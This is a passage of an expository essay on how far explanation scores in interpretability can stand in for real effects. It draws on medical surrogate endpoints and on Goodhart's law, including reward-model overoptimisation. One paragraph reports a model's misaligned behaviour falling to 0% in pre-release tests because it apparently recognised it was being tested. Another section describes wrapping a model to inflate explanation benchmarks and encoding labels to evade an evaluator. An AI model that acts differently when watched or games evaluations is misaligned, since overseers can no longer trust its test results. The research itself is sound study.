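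Prentice also stresses that a measure is a surrogate only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a useful surrogate for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

The main condition can be hard to satisfy even in theory. Prentice considers using "advanced" breast cancer instead of death from breast cancer to compare screening programmes. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are almost never fatal, but narrow enough that, once a woman has an advanced cancer, her risk of dying from it no longer depends on whether she had been screened.

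To check the condition with data, a researcher needs the true endpoint in both groups, so she must already have run the kind of trial she hoped to avoid. She then has to argue from the absence of a remaining treatment effect, which a small study could have missed. Passing the check also doesn't show that the surrogate causes the outcome, because comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is not the same as setting that value by experiment, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

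### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* named the worst case the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even when the surrogate satisfies several of the formal definitions statisticians have proposed.

*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) covers when the paradox can arise. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists the three questions VanderWeele suggests asking about any proposed surrogate.

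A surrogate can mislead if the treatment harms patients by a path that bypasses it. In the six-patient example, this path accounts for the missing 3 points. Hormone therapy presumably harms the heart in this way, perhaps by making blood clot more easily in the coronary arteries.

A surrogate and an outcome can be correlated because they share a common cause. For example, patients with mild disease tend to do well on every measure, so the surrogate predicts survival among patients. But a drug that improves the surrogate without making the disease milder may not improve survival.

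A treatment can raise the average surrogate but lower the average outcome, even when an increase in the surrogate helps or does nothing in every patient. Suppose the treatment raises the surrogate by 2 points in three quarters of patients, but the surrogate has no effect on their outcomes. In the remaining quarter, it lowers the surrogate by 2 points, and their outcomes fall by the same amount. The average surrogate rises by 1 point (¾ × 2 − ¼ × 2), but the average outcome falls by half a point because the surrogate affects the outcome only in the patients whose surrogate fell.

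A related problem arises when a surrogate counts unlike things together. Some adenomas (growths in the colon) can become cancer and others never will. Suppose a drug lowers the share of people with an adenoma from 40% to 30% but raises the dangerous share of adenomas from 10% to 15%. The share of people with a dangerous adenoma then rises from 4% to 4.5%. If those adenomas are as likely as before to become cancer, more people get cancer even though fewer have adenomas. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* reports a similar shift in a trial of the drug finasteride, where there were fewer prostate cancers overall but a larger proportion were high-grade.

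### Patients and trials

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, separate two associations that people often confuse. At the individual level, patients with a better surrogate have better outcomes, which researchers can test in any series of patients. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Testing this requires several randomised trials, each of which contributes one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome.

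Their example of a gap between the levels is breast cancer treated with drugs before surgery. In some patients, the surgeon then finds no cancer left in the tissue, which is called a complete response. In an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had relapses and other events at 0.44 times the rate of the others. But the effects of treatments on the response rate explained 3% of the variation in their effects on event-free survival (95% confidence interval 0% to 25%). A complete response can therefore help a doctor judge how a patient is likely to fare, but it can't be used to show that a drug prevents relapses. With only 12 varied trials, though, the result doesn't rule out a modest relation.

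Disease-free survival was strongly associated with overall survival at both the patient and trial levels in a different group, patients who received drugs against HER2-positive breast cancer after surgery. The correlation was 0.90 among patients. At the trial level, disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation (67% to 100%) after the researchers excluded one outlying trial.

Buyse and colleagues attribute the gap between the levels to direct effects, common causes and, arguably most important in their view, doctors seeing the surrogate and acting on it. If patients without a complete response get more aggressive treatment after surgery, they may catch up, and a drug with a lower response rate may end up with the same survival as one with a higher rate. This can happen even if the surrogate lies on the only causal path from the drug to survival.

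Evidence that a measure can replace the effect can also go out of date. In ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time until the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the figure fell because patients had more effective drugs available after their disease had progressed.

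### Five criteria for a new trial

According to *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, VanderWeele thought the trial-level approach might be the most promising way to evaluate surrogates. Baker (2017) turned this approach into a checklist in *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect*. An analyst plots each earlier trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the true endpoint on the other, and fits a line through the origin. Such a line predicts no effect on the true endpoint when there is none on the surrogate, and swapping the labels of the two treatments doesn't change it.

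Two of the criteria, the sample size multiplier and the prediction separation score, come from this line. Predicting an effect is less precise than measuring it, so a trial that relies on the surrogate needs more patients for the same precision. The sample size multiplier is the factor by which the number of patients increases, and the time saved has to justify that increase. The prediction separation score is the difference between the largest and smallest predicted effects in the earlier trials, divided by the width of the prediction band at its middle. It should be above 1, so that predictions from the surrogate at least separate the strongest treatments from the weakest.

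The remaining three conditions require medical judgment. The new treatment should work by a biological mechanism similar to that of the earlier ones. Doctors should respond to the surrogate with follow-up treatments similar to those used in the earlier trials. The risk of serious harm that appears only after the surrogate has been measured should be small. Statistics from the earlier trials can't establish whether these conditions hold, because all three concern ways the new trial might differ from those trials.

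Evidence that a treatment is harmful doesn't always carry over either. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines overextended CAST's warning by applying it to other drugs of the same class and to other kinds of heart disease without relevant data.

### Conditions for an explanation score

In interpretability, the treatment is a change of method, such as a new SAE architecture, a new dictionary or an extra term in the training objective. The surrogate is the explanation score. The outcome is a measured effect on held-out inputs, such as how strongly steering with a latent changes the model's output on prompts that were not used to choose or tune it. Latents correspond to patients, and a comparison of two methods corresponds to a trial.

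A score can rank the latents within each dictionary correctly and still rank the dictionaries wrongly. Suppose that in a laboratory's old dictionary, every latent's steering effect equals its score. In the new dictionary, the effect equals the score minus 0.3, and the average score is 0.1 higher. A developer who wants the strongest latent in either dictionary should pick the one with the highest score. But if the laboratory switches to the new dictionary because its average score is higher, the average effect falls by 0.2.

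An explanation score can stand in for an effect to the extent that the following conditions hold. They are derived from the medical theory and the experiments on networks, and are not an established standard.

1. The test uses the same intervention as people will use in practice. Prentice's surrogates are relative to a treatment, and the same goes for edits. Bal found a latent whose near-perfect cosine predicted the effect of steering but not that of ablation. The strength of the edit matters too, as does the measure of success.

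2. The association holds at the level of the decision. A developer who is choosing a latent needs a correlation among the latents of her own dictionary. A laboratory that is choosing a method needs to know whether changes that raise the average score also raise the average effect. With the data that Wang and colleagues collected on 90 SAEs, one could pair SAEs that differ in a single design choice and ask whether the difference in interpretability predicts the difference in steering.

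3. Common causes stay fixed wherever the decision leaves them fixed. A description can't cause a steering effect, since the model's later layers never read it, so the two correlate only because something influences both. That something may be what the developer hopes to detect, for instance that the latent matches a variable the model really computes with. Or it may be the latent's depth in the network. If she has already settled on a layer, a correlation that comes from depth is useless to her, and only latents from that layer can provide the evidence.

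4. Both measurements beat a null baseline. A change in training that adds many single-token latents, like those that scored well in random networks, could raise the average score without capturing anything more of what the model has learned. For the effect, the baseline is an edit of the same size in a random direction, since almost any large push changes the output somehow.

5. The score and the effect come from independent measurements. The steered text needs its own judge and a measure of success that doesn't depend on the description, because a faulty description would otherwise lower both numbers.

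6. The score predicts the effects of new methods, with a stated error. A correlation among old methods gives no error for the next one. The laboratory can leave out each earlier method in turn, predict its effect from the others, and report how far off the predictions were.

7. The relation survives the optimisation that people intend to apply. The link between extra beats and death came from patients whose hearts differed for natural reasons, but the drugs reduced the beats in another way. If a laboratory plans to train on the score, or to keep the best of hundreds of descriptions, then its test has to include dictionaries or descriptions that it produced in that way.

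Requiring a stated error is more demanding than it looks. Suppose four changes to a laboratory's SAEs raised the average score by 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.08, and raised the share of prompts on which steering succeeded by 0.01, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.06, respectively. The correlation is 0.76. The best line through the origin has a slope of 0.73, so a fifth change that raises the score by 0.03 should raise steering success by about 0.02. But the 95% prediction interval runs from −0.03 to 0.07, so the change could make steering worse. The score would have to rise by about 0.09, more than in any of the earlier changes, before the whole interval lay above zero. The calculation also ignores errors in measuring the four changes and assumes that the fifth is of the same kind.

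Some uses of a score don't have to meet all seven conditions. A developer who only wants to know which latent to try first will test it anyway, so a wrong forecast wastes one experiment. The conditions on independent measurement and on new methods matter much more to a laboratory that plans to report the score instead of the effect.

### Measuring the effect directly

The analogy with medicine is weakest in how much time a surrogate saves. In the breast cancer trials that measured disease-free survival, it took about 6 years for a fifth of the patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so using this surrogate could halve the length of a trial. Steering a language model on a prompt takes seconds, so a developer with a handful of latents and a known purpose can skip the surrogate and measure the effect.

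An interpretability researcher can run a model on the same prompt with and without an edit, which gives the effect for each prompt and shows whether a latent helps on some prompts and does harm on others. Doctors can't do the same with a drug, because a patient either takes it or doesn't, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. Laboratories can also assign methods to models as they like and train as many dictionaries as their budgets allow, whereas medical statisticians often have too few trials for a trial-level analysis.

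A surrogate can still be useful when there are too many effects to measure. Testing each of the 131,072 latents in one layer on 50 prompts takes about 6.6 million runs for a single steering strength. A laboratory might do this for one behaviour, but not for every behaviour that could interest it. It may also want to know about an outcome that only people can judge, or about a model that doesn't exist yet. But these cases also have the fewest measured effects to validate a score against.

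### The pragmatic reply

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this kind of theory. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, recommends choosing a real goal, finding a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and using whatever method does best on that task. A proxy task is good if success on it would make you believe you had come closer to the goal. On this view, researchers don't need to prove that a proxy that works has identified the right structure inside the model.

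The team's own experience with SAEs is the best evidence for this approach, because they learned more from testing SAEs on tasks than from reconstruction scores. During much of 2024, they measured progress by how accurately and sparsely an SAE reconstructed activations. The scores improved, but the team could not say what a given reconstruction error meant for any use of the SAE. They then predicted that probes built on SAE latents would generalize better than ordinary probes to unfamiliar data, and this was mostly wrong. SAEs also worked poorly when the team tried to use them to remove knowledge from a model, but they were useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

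Another of their examples comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They could learn that the original tests were unreliable without a full account of the model's internals.

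Joshi and colleagues agree that reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability scores reveal little about what a model has learned. But they argue that the pragmatic criterion assumes identification, which it was meant to avoid. Success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also solve the task but fail on the goal. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and SAE probes that similarly fail on unfamiliar data, a failure they attribute to training data that did not determine which features should generalise.

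The 8% figure from the steering result reflects how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, but only if subtracting the steering vector removed the suspicion and did little else. Joshi and colleagues warn that a steering vector may mix several concepts, so the edit itself might have pushed the model towards misconduct. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same length is one way to check.

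The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. The DeepMind post warns that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks, and tells researchers to ask regularly how a proxy could diverge from the goal and what happens on a different distribution. Joshi and colleagues don't demand a complete description of the model. They suggest that it may be enough for steering to identify a group of related directions together, whereas editing a single fact may require identifying each one separately.

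They disagree about the failed SAE probes. Joshi and colleagues say that identifiability makes such failures predictable, but they explained this one only after an ordinary experiment had revealed it. In simple cases, their theory can show what is missing. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the training data, no method that relies on those changes can separate them, and a researcher can check for this before training anything. Verifying such assumptions for every concept in a large language model is harder.

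In medicine, Buyse and colleagues accept that a strong trial-level association is useful for prediction even if the surrogate is not on the causal path, so a surrogate with a good record can be enough for new treatments that resemble the old ones. But Baker's checklist includes similarity of mechanism, because that record may not extend to a drug that works differently. Similarly, a laboratory that replaces SAEs with an unrelated method has to measure effects again before it can rely on the old score.

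## What happens to a proxy when it is selected on or optimised

Researchers who have checked a score on a random sample of latents will want to use that score to choose latents. Only the high-scoring latents then matter, and the relation between score and effect may be different among them than in the random sample.

### Choosing by a weak score

Across the SAEs that Wang and colleagues compared, interpretability and steering had a correlation of about 0.45. Suppose the same correlation held among the latents of one dictionary, which the study did not test, and that both quantities were normally distributed. The 10% of latents with the highest scores would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean score. Their average effect would be

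0.45 × 1.75 ≈ 0.79

standard deviations above the mean effect. A developer who could rank the latents by effect directly would get 1.75. Selecting on the score captures 45% of the possible gain, and this share is the same however many latents she keeps.

About 29% of the latents in the top tenth by score would also be in the top tenth by effect, compared with 10% of a random sample. About 19% would have below-average effects. Selecting by score would therefore be much better than picking at random, although the chosen latents would be less exceptional in their effects than in their scores.

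She can do better by measuring the effects of a few latents. The best of ten random latents has an expected effect of 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, about twice what she gets by relying on the score alone. If she draws the ten from the top tenth by score, the expected effect of the best one rises to about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. A weak score is therefore more useful for choosing which latents to test than for replacing the tests.

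### Rare, large errors

These figures depend on the shape of the errors. Suppose that a latent's score is the sum of its value (the quantity of interest) and an independent error, and that both are standard normal. Value and error then contribute equally on average, so a latent with a score of s has an expected value of s/2. For a score of 4, the expected value is 2, and for a score of 6, it is 3. The developer has to halve each score to estimate the value, but a higher score always means a higher expected value.

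Now suppose that the scoring pipeline fails for one latent in a hundred, and that the errors for those latents have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. A latent with a score of 6 now has an expected value of only 0.34. The score probably comes from a large error caused by a pipeline failure, because a high value and an ordinary error rarely add up to 6.

| Share of latents kept | Average value, all errors ordinary | Average value, 1% of errors large | Kept latents with large errors |
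|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.20 | 4% |
| Top 2% | 1.71 | 1.45 | 19% |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 1.30 | 36% |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.17 | nearly 100% |

Stricter selection always helps if the errors are ordinary, but if a few are large, it helps only until the developer keeps about 2% of the latents. Selecting more strictly than that undoes most of the gain. A check on a random sample would probably miss the problem, because 99 latents in 100 behave as before.

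A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error always divides its probability by about the same factor. The mixture in the table behaves like a heavy-tailed distribution over this range, although it isn't strictly one because both its parts are normal.

Many explanation scores are accuracies or correlations, which cannot exceed 1, so no latent can get an arbitrarily high score. But many latents can still score near the maximum for irrelevant reasons. If 1% of latents do so because, for example, they fire on a single word that is easy to describe, a developer who keeps the top 1% may get little else. When a statistic has no upper limit, heavy-tailed errors can give some latents extreme scores.

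### Weak, strong and benign forms of the law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn this into theorems. They write M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G the quantity of interest and ξ the discrepancy, which they mostly assume is independent of G. They keep the fraction α of candidates with the highest M and study how the correlation between M and G within that group changes as α shrinks. In the weak form of Goodhart's law the correlation goes to zero, and in the strong form it becomes negative.

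| G | ξ | Correlation among the top candidates | Average G among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Exactly zero beyond some threshold | Levels off |
| Normal | Normal | Falls towards zero very slowly | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |

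If both follow power laws and the discrepancy has the thicker tail, the correlation again turns negative.

The negative correlations come from a property of power laws. When a power-law error exceeds a high threshold, the excess tends to be proportional to the threshold. A candidate with a low G needs a larger error to pass, so it tends to overshoot by more and end up with a higher M. Among the candidates that pass, a higher M goes with a lower G.

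El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot one case, with a uniform G and a power-law discrepancy, in which M and G had a correlation above 0.9999 before selection, yet extreme selection brought the average G back to its starting value. From such cases they derive a rough warning that, with a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive. The formula behind this warning assumes a thick-tailed discrepancy and a small amount of noise. Applied to a correlation of 0.45, it would rule out selection altogether, but with normal errors, selection at that correlation helps at every level of strictness, as the arithmetic above shows. Even with thick tails, the threshold can be much more extreme. In another plot, where G also followed a power law, stricter selection became counterproductive only when they kept about one candidate in four million.

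Selection can still work when the correlation between score and value falls. Suppose a score is the sum of value and error, which are independent and both standard normal. The score's correlation with value is 0.71 overall, but 0.38 among the top 10% by score and 0.25 among the top 0.1%. Yet the average value rises from 1.24 in the top 10% to 2.38 in the top 0.1%. The correlation falls because the scores within each top group are so alike. This range restriction complicated the results of Wang and colleagues.

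In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call the law benign if the correlation vanishes but the average G still goes to its maximum. They also redefine the other two forms by what happens to G instead of the correlation. In their weak form, the average G stays below some level short of its maximum, and in their strong form, it falls to its minimum. A uniform G with a power-law discrepancy is therefore strong in the 2024 paper and weak in the 2025 one, so a claim that a proxy shows "strong Goodhart" is unclear without a definition.

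How much harm selection can do depends on whether the proxy's error is independent of the true value. If it is, a higher value always makes a candidate more likely to pass a threshold, so the candidates that pass can't be worse on average than a random sample. Too much selection can still lose the gains made by milder selection.

Without independence there is no such floor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have the thickest tails for the worst candidates, and selection drives the average G towards minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a G that averages 1, with a discrepancy that tends to be large when G is small. At a high threshold m, the average G is about

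(η/m)^(b−1)

where η is the smallest possible discrepancy and a larger b means a thinner tail. With η = 1 and m = 10, the average G is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. Thinner tails make the loss worse here, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. They chose the example to make this point, and for normal variables they found that dependence changed only the speed at which G rises, provided that G varies more than the discrepancy.

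Explanation scores may well have dependent errors, because the single-token latents that they flatter may be among the worst for steering.

A toy simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrates how much can be lost by selecting on a proxy. They scored 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm with a measure that underestimated how easily a user becomes addicted. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The highest-scoring version had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the version that satisfied the user most.

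In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for heavy-tailed errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They first proved a result for errors that are independent of the value. As selection becomes more extreme, the average value returns to its starting point if the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the value, and rises without limit if the errors have light enough tails and the value has no upper bound. They then examined the scores of two open reward models. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, and one, from random strings of tokens, was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of the value, as the proof requires.

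They also proved that a common safeguard can fail. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour, as measured by the KL divergence between the two output distributions. If rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can very occasionally produce a hugely overrated answer and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high, even though the divergence is close to zero and the answers are no better.

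Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs in simulation on a proxy reward under increasing optimisation pressure and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, which gave 30,400 data points in total, the true reward peaked and then ended lower. The environments were small, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares, the rewards were random, and each proxy blended the true reward with a second random one. The 19.3% figure includes even slight drops and would change if the proxies were generated differently, so it is weak evidence about explanation scores.

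### Telling four variants apart

Manheim and Garrabrant classify proxy failures as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial. These often occur together but need different remedies, so it helps to know which caused a given failure.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. If a laboratory scores every latent once and keeps the best, some of those latents were lucky in the texts the pipeline drew. The laboratory can test for this by fitting a line that predicts effect from score before it selects. If the failure is purely regressional, the effects of the chosen latents scatter around that line, although they are less exceptional than the scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayes' rule. In the example with two standard normal quantities, this means halving each score. The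 correction calibrates the forecasts, but it changes the ranking only if some latents have noisier scores than others.

In **extremal** Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relation between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, the relation was a simplification that worked well enough in the ordinary range. For example, a developer who uses a gradient to choose the steering strength with the largest predicted effect will pick the largest strength available, where the prediction is least accurate. In the second, the relation itself changes at some point. For example, steering might improve with the score up to 0.8 and get worse above it, because most of the latents above 0.8 fire on a single token.

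The test for an extremal failure is to measure the effects of latents across the whole range of scores, without changing the latents or the scoring. If there is such a failure, a line fitted to ordinary scores predicts effects accurately in the middle of the range but wrongly at the top. By this test, the rare large errors in the table are also an extremal failure, even though they started as noise. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between extremal and regressional failures to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation, and says extremal failures are harder to anticipate.

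In a **causal** failure, someone intervenes and breaks the link between the proxy and the quantity of interest. In both variants so far, people only choose among latents that already exist. In the simplest causal form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone changes only the measure. Suppose a laboratory has a language model write 300 descriptions of the language latent and keeps the one with the highest score. The score rises but the effect of steering does not change, even though better scores may still go with larger effects across latents.

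A laboratory can also intervene on a shared cause of the score and the effect, for example by taking all its latents from one favourable layer. Both may improve, but depth no longer varies among the latents, so it no longer contributes to the correlation between score and effect.

To detect a causal failure, the laboratory has to pick latents at random, raise their scores by the method it intends to use, and measure the effects before and after.

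The last variant, **adversarial**, involves another party with its own goals. A company that sells dictionaries might learn which scoring texts a customer uses and tune its descriptions to them. To check for this, the customer can keep a second set of texts secret. If the company's lead shrinks on the secret set, while dictionaries made before the scoring texts were announced score about the same on both sets, the likely reason is that the company knew the test. This comparison can't establish intent, because a company that innocently tuned on the public texts would also do worse on the secret ones.

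This is one reason to doubt that the four variants belong in a single list. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is very broad and refers to agents, while the other variants have statistical definitions. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the adversary as bringing about one of the other three, so the category identifies who caused a failure but not how it happened. The reply also casts doubt on whether the original law was about regressional effects. Regressional effects can occur without any relationship collapsing, since the regression line that predicts effect from score can be the same before and after selection.

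The boundary of the causal variant is also unclear. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes it as a generalisation of the regressional variant. In its example, length correlates with quality because informative answers are both long and good. A reward model learns to favour length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call this causal, because it involves selection without an intervention. According to the 2022 paper, the two variants should look alike in its experiments, so telling them apart takes the before-and-after test rather than a curve of quality against optimisation.

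### Explanations that highlight words

The fullest demonstration in interpretability concerns explanations that highlight the words in a text that mattered most to a model's decision. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023; conference version 2024), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues set out to raise two well-known families of scores without improving any explanation.

The first family comes from a benchmark called ERASER. Let x be the text, ê the highlighted words, x∖ê the rest, ŷ the label that the model predicts for the whole text, and f(ŷ | ·) the probability it gives to that label. Then

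comprehensiveness = f(ŷ | x) − f(ŷ | x∖ê)

sufficiency = f(ŷ | ê) − f(ŷ | x)

Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence when someone deletes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is high if the highlighted words alone keep it confident. (Hsia and colleagues reversed the sign of the original sufficiency score so that higher is better for both.)

For example, a model is 70% confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. The explanation highlights "like", "acting is" and "great". Without those words, the input is "I this movie. The" and the model's confidence falls to 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. With only those words, its confidence is 80%, so sufficiency is 0.1. The sum of the two scores cannot exceed 1, because the confidence on the full text cancels out and leaves the confidence on the highlighted words minus the confidence on the rest, f(ŷ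 | ê) − f(ŷ | x∖ê).

"I this movie. The" does not look like a review, and Hsia and colleagues exploited this. They trained a second network, the case detector, to recognise whether a text is complete, consists only of the words highlighted for a particular label, or is what remains after their removal. With two labels this makes five cases. They then wrapped the original model as follows:

- If the text is complete, the original model answers as usual.
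- If it consists of the words highlighted for a label, the wrapper gives that label a probability of 1.
- If it is the remainder after their removal, the wrapper gives that label a probability of 0.

On ordinary reviews the wrapped model makes the same predictions for the same reasons, so its explanations stay the same. But each score includes the model's confidence on an altered text, and the wrapper sets that confidence to the value that maximises the score.

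The researchers tried this with three established highlighting methods and with random highlights, marking 10% of the words each time. Attention uses the model's internal weights on each word, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path to the input, and LIME fits a simple model to the outputs on altered copies of the text. The table gives scores before and after wrapping, on film reviews (Movies) and yes-or-no questions (BoolQ).

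| Method | Comprehensiveness, Movies | Sum of both scores, Movies | Comprehensiveness, BoolQ | Sum of both scores, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.07 → 0.80 | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.18 → 0.74 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 1.00 |
| Random words | – | – | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

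The models' F1 scores on complete texts did not change on either dataset (92.4 and 58.4). On BoolQ, random highlights scored 0.77 with the wrapper, compared with 0.16 for the best established method without it. The table omits random words for Movies because the paper prints the same six numbers for them as for BoolQ. Those numbers can't be right for Movies, because the model is about 99% confident on complete reviews and sufficiency therefore can't reach the printed value of 0.12. The paper's averages for Movies include these numbers, so they are slightly off, but the other rows are enough to establish the effect.

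Most of the gain came from comprehensiveness, because the original scores had more room to improve there. Deleting the words that the three established methods highlighted still left the original model 61% to 82% confident on film reviews, presumably because a long review repeats its verdict. The wrapped scores fall short of the maximum mainly because the case detector makes mistakes. On two other datasets, these mistakes also lowered F1 by at most 1.5 points. The conference version by Hsia and colleagues therefore claims only near-identical explanations. LIME poses a particular risk because it relies on altered texts that the detector might mistake for the benchmark's.

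Scores based on deletions are interventional, but wrapping a model can still raise them artificially. The wrapped model behaves differently from the unwrapped one only on texts that nobody would write. The scores accurately measure how the wrapped model handles reviews with parts deleted, but researchers read them as evidence of how it handles whole reviews. The two models resemble the two response functions in the proof by Guo and colleagues, except that here someone made them differ on purpose to raise a score.

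In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the agent who builds the wrapper is adversarial and the mechanism is metric manipulation. Wrapping a model at random and comparing how it treats whole reviews before and after would reveal the manipulation immediately, but the scores alone would not.

### Encoding the label

The second family, EVAL-X, was meant to detect a different failure. Some systems first extract a few words from a text and then classify the text from those words alone. If both steps are trained together, the extractor can classify the text itself and encode the answer in its selection, for example by selecting a full stop when a review is positive and a comma when it is negative. The classifier would then be accurate, but the extracted "explanation" would contain no reasons for the classification.

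EVAL-X uses an independent evaluator, a network trained to predict the true label from texts with random words missing. The evaluator then receives only the extracted words. It cannot infer the label from a full stop, so its accuracy should fall well below the system's own. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than ten percentage points as detection.

They evaded it by encoding the predicted label in words that the evaluator can interpret. For each word in the training data, they calculated how much more often it appears in texts with one label than in the others. For each new review, they then output the words from the review that are most typical of the label the model predicted, such as "superb" and "wonderful" for a positive prediction. They chose these words without using any information about how the model reached its prediction.

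The model's accuracy on film reviews was 92.5%. The evaluator reached 83.7% from ten words chosen in this way, just inside the limit, and 92.4% from 100 words. EVAL-X did detect the shortest codes, since accuracy was 61.5% with one word and 77.6% with five. The ten-word result is uncertain because accuracy varied by about five points between evaluators trained from different random starts.

Someone with the evaluator's weights can do even better by trying the words of a review one at a time and outputting any that makes the evaluator predict the desired label. A single word is then enough to match the model's accuracy. When the weights were unavailable, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and combined their votes. This code passed the accuracy limit with 50 or more words.

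A stricter statistical test would not have caught these codes either. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that if an explanation is computed from the text alone, the part it highlights can't, on average, make the true label more predictable than the full text does. An explanation that does must have had access to the true label. Hsia and colleagues used only the predicted label, which the model had computed from the text, so their codes can make the true label as predictable as the full text does, but not more.

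It is debatable how badly EVAL-X fails here. Words such as "superb" are evidence that a review is positive, and Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that EVAL-X is geared more towards justifying the label than explaining the model. The code gives a reader some evidence for the label but no information about what the model relied on, because it would produce the same words for any model that made the same prediction.

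### Gaming a metric or using it

Hsia and colleagues argue that optimising a metric within the rules is not mere gaming, because "inspiring such efforts is the very purpose of a benchmark". This is their reply to the objection that no serious researcher would submit a wrapped model. They blame the metric, since a good one is hard to raise without making the progress that people want. Their example is the ImageNet competition, where reducing the error rate required advances in computer vision. They leave open the possibility of good explanation metrics, but researchers may need to propose and criticise several first, as they did with formal notions of privacy before settling on differential privacy.

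Their standard is that efforts to optimise a metric must *necessarily* bring the desired improvement. Few metrics would meet it without rules limiting how they may be optimised. ImageNet accuracy, for example, is informative only because entrants may not train on the test images. A benchmark could likewise forbid case detectors. That would rule out a deliberate wrapper, but it would be hard to enforce when a large network had unintentionally been trained to treat mutilated texts differently.

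Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that a score can be valid at first but lose validity as researchers use it. If researchers validate a score on an initial set of systems and then build new systems to raise it, the initial set no longer represents the new systems, and the validation no longer applies.

Schuff and colleagues' evidence comes from HotpotQA, a public leaderboard for systems that answer a question and list the sentences that support the answer. It ranks systems by joint-F1, which measures how well both the answer and the sentences match those chosen by human annotators. Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones, with five raters per system. They then calculated the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between joint-F1 and the ratings for the submitted systems in a moving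 twelve-month window. The correlation fell from moderately positive to low and in some cases negative values.

We would expect this pattern if the score had become a weaker proxy over time, but the evidence is thin. With ten systems spread over several years, each window contains only a few, and among three systems tau can take just four values. Later systems may also have had more similar scores, and this range restriction would lower tau even if the relationship between joint-F1 and the ratings had not changed. A stronger test would have people rate many more systems from each year and check whether a line fitted to the early systems' scores and ratings still predicts the ratings of the late ones.

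The two accounts call for different remedies. A metric that can be maximised as soon as it is introduced, as Hsia and colleagues did with comprehensiveness, needs replacing. A metric that becomes less valid over time needs to be revalidated periodically on systems built with the metric in mind. Schuff and colleagues suspect that using several scores would have slowed the decline, and Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest combining proxies. This should help most when the proxies have unrelated errors. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have related errors, since a single case detector raised both scores.

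## Training dictionaries and models on an interpretability score

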